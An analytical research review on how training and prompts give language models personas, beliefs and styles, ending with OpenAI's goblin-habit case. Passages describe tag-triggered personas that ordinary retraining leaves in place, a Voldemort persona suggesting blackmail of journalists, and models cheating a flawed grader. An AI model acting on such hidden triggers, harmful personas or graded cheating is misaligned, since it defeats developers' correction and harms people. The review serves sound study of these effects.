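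The researchers report that putting documents about a habit in the prompt could change the model's behaviour, but documents about a belief did not. The change was not specific to Qwen, however. The score for refusing questions about China varied little between system prompts and was higher under the Claude prompt than under the Qwen prompt.

For a third habit, reward hacking, one set of documents described Qwen as doing it more than other models, and another described Qwen as doing it less. The researchers measured the effect on political sycophancy, a related trait that was not the documents' main subject. Under the Qwen prompt, sycophancy rose after the first set and fell after the second, while under the Claude prompt it was about the same after both.

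It was also about the same after either set when the model had the long Qwen prompt or no system prompt. The long prompt most resembles a real product's, so this habit might not have appeared in a deployed assistant. The false beliefs about enzymes did appear under the long prompt.

### Can a persona lack knowledge that the model has?

A persona with a false belief gives a wrong answer. A persona could also lack a true belief, in which case the model should say that it does not know. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on facts such as Mark Carney's victory in the 2025 Canadian election. They also trained it on the concept of a knowledge cutoff and on the true statement that Qwen3's cutoff is October 2024. A character with that cutoff should not know who won. The model refused to answer questions about these events at the following rates:

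| System prompt | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Qwen | 5% |
| Long | 6% |
| Role-play | 17% |

The order fits the predictor hypothesis, but the rates are low. Before the model learned the facts, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the prompt, so whether the model knew the answer mattered much more than whether its character should have known it. The difference between 2% and 5% is also too small to be strong evidence on its own.

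The result is more striking with the long prompt, which gives a cutoff of January 2025 and instructs Qwen to acknowledge this limit when a user asks about later events. Ten of the eleven listed events happened after that date, yet the model refused only 6% of the time. It may sometimes have answered with a warning, which would not count as a refusal.

The test also requires the model to combine an event's date with Qwen3's cutoff and conclude that Qwen3 would not know about the event. Models are poor at two-step inferences like this when they do not write out the steps, so Qwen3-32B might be able to play an ignorant character but fail to realise that it should. Partly for this reason, the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B.

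Experiments that state the character's limits in the prompt avoid this problem, and many models still fail them. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character could not perceive some piece of information. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech in a language they did not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above guessing. Most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived, but still wrote characters who used the hidden information.

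Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, so it is not inevitable. But errors in two of those five rose from near zero to 13 and 21 points when Zhang changed both the scene's layout and the character's description. The reliable solution was to give the model only the information the character had.

A persona's claim not to know something is also weak evidence that the knowledge has no effect. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6 played people who had never heard of a real item, and they never claimed to know it. Their knowledge of the item still influenced their ratings when it had a good reputation, but not clearly when it had a bad one.

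### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a broader explanation, the persona selection model, for why documents about a character can change an assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, the character that post-training refines. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names can make it answer as if it were the 19th century and the United States had 38 states. A character who uses such names probably lives in that period.

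On this view, a written description is another kind of evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues explain Pangolin's replies in German this way. The Qwen3-32B results fit this view if the model treats "Qwen3" as a character and becomes more like the described Qwen3 when the prompt uses that name. This view includes no prediction about how strongly the default assistant should identify with the name, so the low rate with no system prompt neither supports nor contradicts the view.

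Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything that an AI assistant does. They describe several possibilities:

- An operating system runs the character but has no aims of its own. The predictor hypothesis is close to this.
- A router chooses which character to play, and this choice can serve an aim that none of the characters has.
- An actor is a second human-like character who plays the Assistant, and who may distort the part.
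- An author shapes the story around the Assistant, which could turn a helpful character into a corrupt one.
- A "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

The router could produce a kind of ignorance the cutoff experiment looked for. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, but the system still withholds information it has learned. The cutoff results suggest that Qwen3-32B does not easily switch in this way based on documents alone.

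The Assistant's traits can also appear in text it is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would pose a pleasant probability problem if it landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pre-trained model typically gave each side about 50% across many versions of the test, including some with the tasks swapped.

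This result could come from a shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences, or from an operating system in which the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that post-training can spread a preference beyond the character it was meant for.

In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, one reader objected that the evidence for the persona selection model could have been read as support whatever the results were. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on insecure code had left models well behaved, supporters could have said that the theory predicted this. An author replied that the training examples contain security flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which is not typical of an honest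 mistake. The reader disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

The objection is a good reason to give more weight to predictions made in advance. Another reader proposed a way to test such a prediction. A developer would train a model on documents about John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch art and the beach. The developer would then train the assistant to like the beach and check whether it prefers football or basketball. If the theory is right, its preference should depend on how many documents described each character.

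### Obeying the prompt as an instruction

A simpler explanation for the Qwen3-32B results is that the model treats a statement of its identity as an instruction to play Qwen3. The role-play prompt gives that instruction explicitly, and it produced the highest rates of both false beliefs and refusals. The researchers find this explanation very plausible. They note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets companies give Claude a custom persona with a different name and personality, and that Alibaba may have trained Qwen to accept similar requests.

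However, obedience alone does not explain the results. Even when the prompt contained the documents describing Qwen3's error and an explicit instruction to imitate Qwen3, the model did not make the error. The instruction seems to work only in combination with something the model learned in training.

The researchers propose a better test, which they have not yet run. They would ask the model about itself under a persona's system prompt, train it to give the same answers without the prompt, and then test it with no system prompt. If the false belief remained, obedience to the prompt could not be the cause, but if it disappeared, role-play would be the more likely explanation.

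A company may not need this answer to predict its assistant's behaviour, because products often have long system prompts that state a name. But the answer matters for ordinary use without a system prompt, where the model has no instruction to obey.

The researchers consider their study a negative result. They had thought the model might adopt Qwen3's errors much more strongly, and they conclude that it mostly behaves as if it simply were Qwen3. Their conclusion seems right for harmful beliefs and missing knowledge. The evidence for a persona-specific belief is better for obscure, harmless facts, though it comes from one model and a few questions per belief.

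### Taking on an identity from biographical facts

A model can adopt a whole identity from a few facts in its prompt, although the model in the Qwen3-32B experiment did not adopt a belief from documents in its prompt. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), gave Llama 3.3 70B short, harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life that did not name him. One pair consisted of a question about where "you" were born and a first-person answer giving the place as Austria, near the German border. The researchers then asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth.

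With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified as Hitler in half of its answers. The rate followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising quickly. On five open questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, the average score for good behaviour fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little chance to show in many of the answers.

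These facts probably succeeded where the documents about Qwen3 failed because the facts were presented as the character's own earlier answers in a conversation. The documents only described Qwen3, and they described its belief as false. The character was also already familiar to the model. Even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names did not change the model's identity, although fine-tuning on the same kinds of data can have broad effects.

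Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models, and identity adoption passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misbehaviour, but models given harmful personas voiced those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

The instruction-following objection applies here too. A reader who tried to reproduce the first experiment found that Llama sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same thing, and agreed that a model that adopts a persona from facts in the prompt is largely role-playing. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuning produces a persona the model is less aware of playing. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that both prompting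 and ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers barely changed the model's internal signs of what is true.

A model can also claim an identity without acting on it. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 the persona of the fictional villain Voldemort through facts in the prompt, a system prompt or fine-tuning. In every case, the model confidently gave its name as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given facts in the prompt refused, while a fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material about them. A two-sentence system prompt changed the model's identity at least as deeply as fine-tuning did. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the same kind of prompt, so these results depend heavily on the model.

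### Tying an identity to a tag

A small formatting change can confine the identity to part of a conversation. In the first study, Berczi and colleagues put equal numbers of two kinds of example in the prompt. The facts about Hitler had a tag before and after them, while ordinary AI answers, such as that it has no birthplace, had none. When the final question had the tags, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the normal assistant. Tagging the AI answers instead reversed the result, which shows that the effect depended on which examples were tagged.

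They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 tagged facts and on ordinary answers. When the tag was present, this model identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Adding tagged examples of normal AI answers to the prompt reduced the rate to 0%, while adding untagged examples of the same kind raised it to 72%.

The model seems to have learned to answer tagged and untagged questions differently. Training on normal answers without the tag matched how it already answered untagged questions, so that training didn't teach it to drop the persona when the tag returned. A developer who tried to remove such a persona with ordinary, untagged examples could leave it in place, or even strengthen it.

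## Facts and style compared under matched conditions

Most of the experiments so far taught only facts or only traits, and they also differed in their models, training texts and tests. Any of these differences could explain why one kind of content spread further than the other. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained both kinds into Google's Gemini 1.5 models and looked at which differences affected the results.

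### Tone and Wikipedia facts

They began with two common uses of fine-tuning. For the first, they had a language model rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,500 short conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They trained a separate version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 to 700 conversations in each tone and gave every version the same 100 new messages. For each message, a second model had to match the ten replies to the ten tones.

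It matched 96.3% of the replies correctly, compared with an average of 10% for random matching. (The paper gives 30% for random matching, which seems to be a mistake.) It matched the whole set without error in 94.7% of cases. Together, the two success rates imply that when it made errors, it misplaced about seven of the ten replies on average. That looks more like an occasional breakdown in the matching than regular confusion between two similar tones.

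For the second use, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The trained models correctly answered only 11% of questions such as what heat index the Philippine town of Iba recorded on 28 April 2024.

The 96.3% tone score and the 11% fact score measure different things. A model passes the tone test if its replies are distinguishable from nine others, but the fact test requires a specific answer. The tone models were also tested on the same kind of message they were trained on, while the fact models were trained on long articles and tested on short questions.

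A closer counterpart to the Wikipedia test would be to train a model on articles about a sarcastic chatbot and see whether it became sarcastic. Berglund and colleagues ran chatbot experiments of this kind, and training on paraphrased descriptions alone produced the described behaviour only 17% of the time.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab argue that there is no sharp boundary between teaching a style and teaching a fact. A developer could train a model to write in British English, to write as if it were British, to act like an England player at the World Cup, or to act as if England had won, which amounts to teaching it that England won. They therefore tested whether more ordinary differences between the two experiments could explain the gap.

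### The matched grid

They varied five factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 20, 200 or 4,000 facts |
| Type of information | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | A real entity, a fictional entity or a persona for the model |
| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles or worked reasoning |
| Test | Direct question, casual question, role-play question, gap in an article, unfinished sentence in an article or reasoning problem |

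One numerical fact was that the referee Gotthard Dietrich issued 317 yellow cards in his career. An emotional fact was that a baker feels deep satisfaction when her dough rises perfectly. The researchers invented all the facts, even those about real entities, and chose obscure entities so that the inventions would not conflict with what the model already knew. Each fact had a contradictory alternative, such as 305 yellow cards, and the researchers chose at random which of the two the model learned.

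Every format provided about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. The researchers discarded test questions that Gemini could not answer even with the relevant information in its prompt. They trained nearly 700 models and gave each one all six tests. Most combinations had ten training runs, but the sets of 200 and 4,000 facts had only one each.

### Question-and-answer data

Accuracy was generally highest when the test resembled the training format. However, training on questions and answers came close to the best result on every test except reasoning. It even beat training on articles when the test was to complete an article. Articles were among the least effective formats, especially for direct questions. Both Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash showed these patterns.

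This explains part of the original gap, because the tone models were trained on conversations and the fact models on articles. Slocum and colleagues succeeded in planting claims with documents, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used about 20 million tokens for each claim, while 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens. Documents can evidently teach a fact well, but it may take far more of them.

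Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab suggest that a model trained on a long article may learn a fact in the middle of it but have trouble retrieving that fact when asked for it directly. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning from retrieval by training small models in two stages.

In the first stage, one model saw the capitals of invented countries only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both models learned a new set of capitals from identical statements. Both could then complete those statements more than 99% of the time. The test was to complete a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training. Jang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of first-stage training:

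| First-stage training | Correct answers in list form |
|---|---|
| Capitals, as statements only | 0.0% |
| Capitals, in five forms | 97.7% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 90.0% |
| Wrong capitals, in one form | 63.9% |

Even practice with wrong answers helped, so the first stage must have taught the model something about how to respond to a type of request, separately from the facts. Training the statement-only model on the new statements for four times as long did not help it with the list form at all.

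A fact may therefore be in the weights even if it doesn't appear in an answer. The effect is probably smaller in chat models, whose post-training already covers many kinds of request. Jang and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they note that size and instruction tuning may change the result. Practice also helped more with some forms than with others. The model trained on five forms answered only 22.7% correctly when the prompt was "X capital:".

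### Numbers and quantity

Gemini learned numerical facts less well than categorical ones, particularly from articles. Its wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude but were often far from the correct figure. In one case it said a campaign had 912 donors instead of 578. The researchers have no convincing explanation for this. Emotional facts were usually at least as easy to learn as categorical ones.

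Some of the difference could come from guessing. A model without the fine-tuning might well guess that a baker feels satisfied when her dough rises, but it has almost no chance of guessing the figure of 317 yellow cards.

Accuracy also fell, roughly following a power law, as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text rose in proportion. The exact shape of this decline is uncertain because each of the larger sets had only one run. But the decline is consistent with the original gap between the tone and Wikipedia models, because each tone model had to learn one thing from hundreds of examples, while each Wikipedia model had to learn hundreds of different facts, many of them numbers.

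### Facts about the model's own persona

Tone is also part of how a model presents itself, whereas a heat index in the Philippines is a fact about the outside world. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab found no clear sign that models learn facts about their own personas much more easily than facts about other subjects. One such persona fact was that Leif, a park ranger, knows more than 750 miles of trails in Yosemite National Park.

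But the comparison is limited because the training data for personas was always role-play, in which the model also answered as the real and fictional entities. In one training example, the model replied as a Dr. Chamberlin to a question about how many students took his seminar on modal logic. Learning to be Chamberlin is very similar to learning to be Leif, so the similar results are unsurprising. The grid cannot show whether a written description teaches a persona as well as it teaches a fact about a plant.

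The grid also measures style differently from the tone experiment. One of Leif's emotional facts is that he speaks about Yosemite with energy and enthusiasm. The tests check whether the model knows this, not whether its answers sound enthusiastic. The researchers conclude that teaching a model about a real event is not fundamentally harder than teaching it a writing style. The grid supports this conclusion for teaching a model statements about a style, but it is much weaker evidence about teaching the style itself.

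The grid also lacks a test under a different persona's prompt. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, such a test showed that a false belief could depend on the name in the prompt. Without one here, Leif's facts might be available to the model whichever character it plays, or only when it plays Leif.

Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, measured style and facts learned from the same examples. They trained a separate adapter for Qwen3-8B on interviews with each of 100 public figures, with about 1,375 questions and answers per person. Each model then answered questions from that person's later interviews, under a prompt to speak as that person:

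| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's personality | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Answers that contradict known facts about the person | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 74.4% | 79.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know. The figures only partly support this. The personality score comes from a language model that rates five traits as low, neutral or high, and a one-step difference on one trait lowers the score by ten points. An average gain of three points therefore amounts to moving one step closer on one trait for about three people in ten.

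The improvement on multiple-choice questions also shows that the models learned some facts, yet they contradicted the facts more often when they answered freely. One possible reason is that the interviews taught the models to give specific, personal answers, which are more likely to be wrong than vague ones.

### Using a learned fact in reasoning

Gemini did poorly on the reasoning problems in the grid, whatever the training format. Training on worked reasoning gave the best results on these problems but weaker results on direct questions.

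Some of these problems come close to ordinary use because they do not ask for the fact directly. In one example of the format, a user asks how many Australian parliamentarians a High Commissioner might realistically try to meet in a four-year term. The model is supposed to recall that Brenton Browder, an invented High Commissioner, met 107. The question never mentions Browder, so the model also has to identify the fact as relevant.

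A low score on such a problem is hard to interpret, since a person could answer sensibly without having heard of Browder. Other problems name their subject, such as how many miles Leif would walk if he hiked half the trails he knows. The check that Gemini could answer each question from its prompt does not make the two situations equal because, as the researchers acknowledge, putting the relevant information in the prompt also hints at which fact to use.

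Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, a question that makes it obvious which facts the model needs.

The models answered well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall each fact perfectly and had been trained on direct answers to the same kind of question about 450 other couples. They could answer immediately when both facts were in the same training document or when one of the facts came from pre-training. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often correctly answer, immediately, who created Kevin's favourite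 language.

The second exception is especially relevant to ordinary answers, because a user's question usually requires the model to combine a newly learned fact with something it already knew. Models should therefore do better in everyday use than their complete failure with two new facts suggests.

Models are still unreliable at combining two facts without written steps when they learned both in pre-training. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) turned off reasoning in three large open models and asked questions that required two facts. They included only questions whose parts the model could answer separately. The models answered 37% to 64% correctly from memory, but 100% when the prompt supplied the facts. With four facts, accuracy from memory was at most 12%. In *Physics of Language Models*, adding 500 tokens of background text to a two-step question removed most of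 even the largest models' small advantage over guessing.

Reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

But more reasoning does not guarantee a model will use a fact correctly. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that models sometimes failed to use facts they had been given, including ones they had already learned, and sometimes reached a wrong conclusion after using every fact correctly. Reasoning is also less likely to help with a question like the one about the High Commissioner, where nothing prompts the model to recall Browder.

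### Swapping styles between two tasks

In a 2026 experiment, Ryd tested whether a model that learns something while writing in one style can still use it in another. Ryd trained a model on two tasks at once, each with its own style. For example, the model might learn to answer questions about recent events in plain text and to solve another kind of problem in bold. Ryd then prompted the model to do each task in each style.

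The three tasks were:

- **Recent facts.** The model answered questions about events in 2024, from a set of 1,429.
- **Table lookup.** The model converted two Greek letters into numbers, subtracted the smaller from the larger and looked up the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from examples.
- **Chess.** The model solved puzzles from the chess website Lichess.

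There were also three pairs of styles: bold or plain text, hedging or confident wording, and step-by-step reasoning or a bare answer. Bolding should be irrelevant to solving a problem, while step-by-step reasoning might directly help.

Ryd's main measure was the performance gap. It is 0 if the model does equally well in both styles, and 1 if it cannot do the task at all in the style it did not practise. The simplest formula with these properties is:

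performance gap = 1 − (accuracy in the swapped style ÷ accuracy in the trained style)

If a hypothetical model answered 80% of questions correctly in its trained style and 72% in the other style, the gap would be 1 − 72/80, or 0.1.

This number is informative only if the model changes style. A model that keeps writing in bold when asked for plain text will score the same as before, and its gap of 0 won't show whether the knowledge carried over. Ryd therefore also measured adherence, the share of answers under the swapped prompt that followed the requested style, and discarded results from the point in training where adherence fell below 50%.

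Even above that limit, low adherence can make the measured gap much smaller than the true one. Suppose the invented model got every question wrong when it used the new style, but used it only half the time. It would still get 40% right overall, because the other half of its answers would be in the old style, and 80% of those would be correct. The measured gap would be 0.5, although the true gap is 1.

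### What carried over

In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recent facts carried over almost completely between bold and plain text and between hedging and confident wording. The gap was only slightly larger for table lookup. Facts therefore do not seem to depend on the surface style in which the model learned them. The evidence for bold and plain text is weaker because adherence fell quickly there. The model may also have already known some of the answers, since about half of the questions concerned events before its training cutoff.

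The result was different when the model learned the facts with step-by-step reasoning but then had to give a bare answer. The gap grew steadily during training, although the questions do not require reasoning. Ryd suggests that the model came to rely on the reasoning text, which a bare answer leaves out. This fits the evidence that thinking helps models recall facts, and Jang and colleagues' finding that retrieval depends strongly on the words just before the answer.

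Chess skill carried over much less well than recent facts, even between surface styles. Late in training, after about 5,000 steps, the model's performance in the swapped style began to fall. This drop must come from the hedging and confident styles, because low adherence left no bold or plain results after about 1,000 steps and almost no reasoning results at all.

Harder tasks may tie a skill more closely to the style in which the model learns it. But chess also requires longer answers than the other tasks, and Ryd does not draw a firm conclusion from so few settings. Chess puzzles that vary in difficulty but have answers of the same length would test this better.

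These results concern recall in response to direct questions. Every question about a recent event already contains the topic that should cue the fact. The experiment shows that a change of surface style need not block recall, but it does not measure whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, or intrusions such as priming. Most of the tests in the Gemini grid have the same limit.

### Styles that followed the topic

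The styles were less flexible than the facts. The model could give the facts in either style, but as training continued, it often used a task's original style even when the prompt asked for the other one. In some cases, adherence to the requested style fell to 0%.

The model had probably learned to treat the topic as a cue for the style, as with fish in the recipe experiment, because every chess puzzle in training came with a request for the same style. Ryd tried teaching the model beforehand to associate each style with a named character in the prompt, but this did not help. Including some examples of each task in both styles would force the model to use the instruction, but it would also train the model on the combination that the experiment was meant to test.

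A company could easily create the same problem by accident. If its training examples about refunds are all formal and those about product features are all playful, the model may keep those styles for those subjects even after the company changes the system prompt. Ryd tested only the two tasks used in each training run, so it is unclear which style, if either, the model would use for a third subject when the prompt did not specify a style.

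## The goblin habit in ChatGPT, a case from a deployed product

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated conversations. OpenAI traced much of the habit to one optional personality. Its report, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), is a rare public account of a trait spreading in a deployed product.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

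The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then found that ChatGPT used the word especially often with users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The Nerdy system prompt cast the model as a nerdy, playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

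To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. The words themselves may not have earned the higher scores, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Training would make goblins more common in either case.

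OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the retirement of Nerdy on 17 March, and the company moved Nerdy's users to the default personality. The notes said the change was meant to simplify the options and improve responses, and did not mention goblins. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never launched with Nerdy, yet creature words were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction like this can hide a habit without changing the model's weights.

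### Concentrated in Nerdy but growing everywhere

If the two shares cover the same period, they show how much more common goblins were in Nerdy responses:

Nerdy rate ÷ rate elsewhere = (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as a non-Nerdy response, assuming that no response used the word more than once. If Nerdy responses tended to repeat it, the true figure is lower. Some of the gap may also come from the users, since people who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more about fantasy games, which often feature goblins.

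OpenAI also tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As they increased under the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This may seem to conflict with the 78-fold gap, but invented rates show how both can be true:

| Personality | Responses per million | Rate before | Mentions before | Rate after | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 3.12% | 780 | 9.36% | 2,340 |
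| All others | 975,000 | 0.04% | 390 | 0.12% | 1,170 |

Both rates triple, so Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of the mentions, and its responses are still 78 times as likely as others to contain one. But the Nerdy rate rises by 6.24 percentage points and the other rate by only 0.08, so narrowness, the difference between the two rates, rises from 3.08 to 9.24 percentage points. By that measure the habit has become more confined to Nerdy, even though the rate outside Nerdy has also tripled.

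Equal proportional growth is what we would expect if training made the same change to the word's log odds in every setting. With the odds defined as P ÷ (1 − P), adding a constant *c* to their logarithm gives:

odds after = eᶜ × odds before

If *c* is 1.1, the odds triple in every setting, and any low probability approximately triples too. This adds many goblins where they were already fairly common but only a few where they were very rare.

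On this account, the training that OpenAI tracked did not tie the habit to the Nerdy prompt, because the ratio between the two settings barely changed. Most of the gap must therefore have existed before that training. It could have come from earlier training or from the prompt itself, which invites whimsical language and which OpenAI says partly explains the quirkiness. Testing a model from before any of this training under both prompts would show how much the prompt contributes.

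The pattern also resembles the straight-line relationships Mukherjee and colleagues found between a trait's rates on two topics. On their probit scale, the invented rates above give a slope of about 0.58, close to the slope they found between medical advice and home repair. The comparison is loose because the rates above are invented and the experiments varied the topic, not the system prompt.

### What the headline figures show about ordinary answers

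The 175% rise is weaker evidence of spread than it looks, because the whole increase could have come from Nerdy, with no increase in ordinary answers. If Nerdy already accounted for two thirds of mentions after the GPT-5.1 launch, all other responses together would have produced a third of 2.75, or about 0.92 times the total before the launch.

Some of the new goblin mentions may have come from other changes at the launch rather than from the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes a default style that was warmer and more conversational than before, and says that its playfulness often surprised early testers. At the same time, the company added a playful, imaginative personality called Quirky and left Nerdy unchanged.

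GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because nobody using it in ChatGPT could select Nerdy. The size of its increase is unclear, because OpenAI's wording could mean that it exceeded GPT-5.4's level from either before or after Nerdy was retired. OpenAI reports that goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after the retirement. By the published shares, they should have fallen by about two thirds, if Nerdy's former users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else. If GPT-5.5 exceeded the level before the drop, its ordinary answers mentioned goblins about three times as often as GPT-5.4's had. If it exceeded only the level after the drop, the increase could be much smaller.

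### Direct transfer and reused outputs

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and it names two ways the habit could have spread from there.

One way the goblin habit could have spread is by direct transfer during reinforcement learning. The model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely under the prompt can make them more likely elsewhere too. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that this can happen without reusing the model's outputs in later training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, always under a prompt that called it an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 41.8% with no system prompt. Before training, it had never cheated in either setting.

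The other is the reuse of model outputs as training data, which can create a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. Goblins become more common in the answers the model produces during training.
4. The company uses some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and mentions goblins more readily.

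The fourth step matters most for ordinary answers. If the company stores a Nerdy answer without its system prompt, the answer becomes a training example for the default assistant, even though the habit in it depended on that prompt. The loop could continue after the company removed the reward, because the examples would still contain goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

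The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. A feedback loop and direct transfer would both produce more goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both would make the habit grow from one model to the next. The parallel growth during training suggests direct transfer, but only if that training included no reused outputs and no other reward that favoured creature words. OpenAI does not say whether it included either.

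GPT-5.5 does not settle the question either. The goblins in its fine-tuning data suggest reuse. But its training began before the company found the cause, so it may have included the Nerdy reward, even though the model launched without Nerdy.

To separate the two routes, OpenAI could train one model with the Nerdy reward but no reused outputs, and another with the reused outputs but no Nerdy reward. If the first model mentioned goblins more often in its ordinary answers, that would show direct transfer. An increase in the second would show the effect of reuse. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so a decline in later models cannot show which change was responsible.

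Existing records might provide a cheaper test. Reuse should raise the rate during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins, while direct transfer should raise it during reinforcement learning. Rates from each stage of each model's training would therefore be very informative, but OpenAI did not publish them. Its written account also omits:

- how often goblins appeared in absolute terms, with or without the Nerdy prompt
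- how many datasets it audited, and how much higher the scores for creature words were
- what share of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words, and whether those examples kept the Nerdy prompt

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

The habit probably did not begin with the Nerdy reward. For *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the language blogger Ace Linguist searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 2024, before OpenAI introduced Nerdy in 2025. One person's chats cannot show how common the word was, but the date fits how reinforcement learning works, since a reward can only strengthen something the model already produces. OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

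The blogger, who always addresses Codex in an authoritative voice, never saw goblins there and suspects that a casual tone triggers them. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and praised its first goblin, after which goblins or tiny hats appeared in every other reply. These are only anecdotes, but the real cue may have been a playful conversation, which the Nerdy prompt was one way to start. If so, goblin mentions without the prompt may have grown mainly in playful chats and changed little in serious ones.

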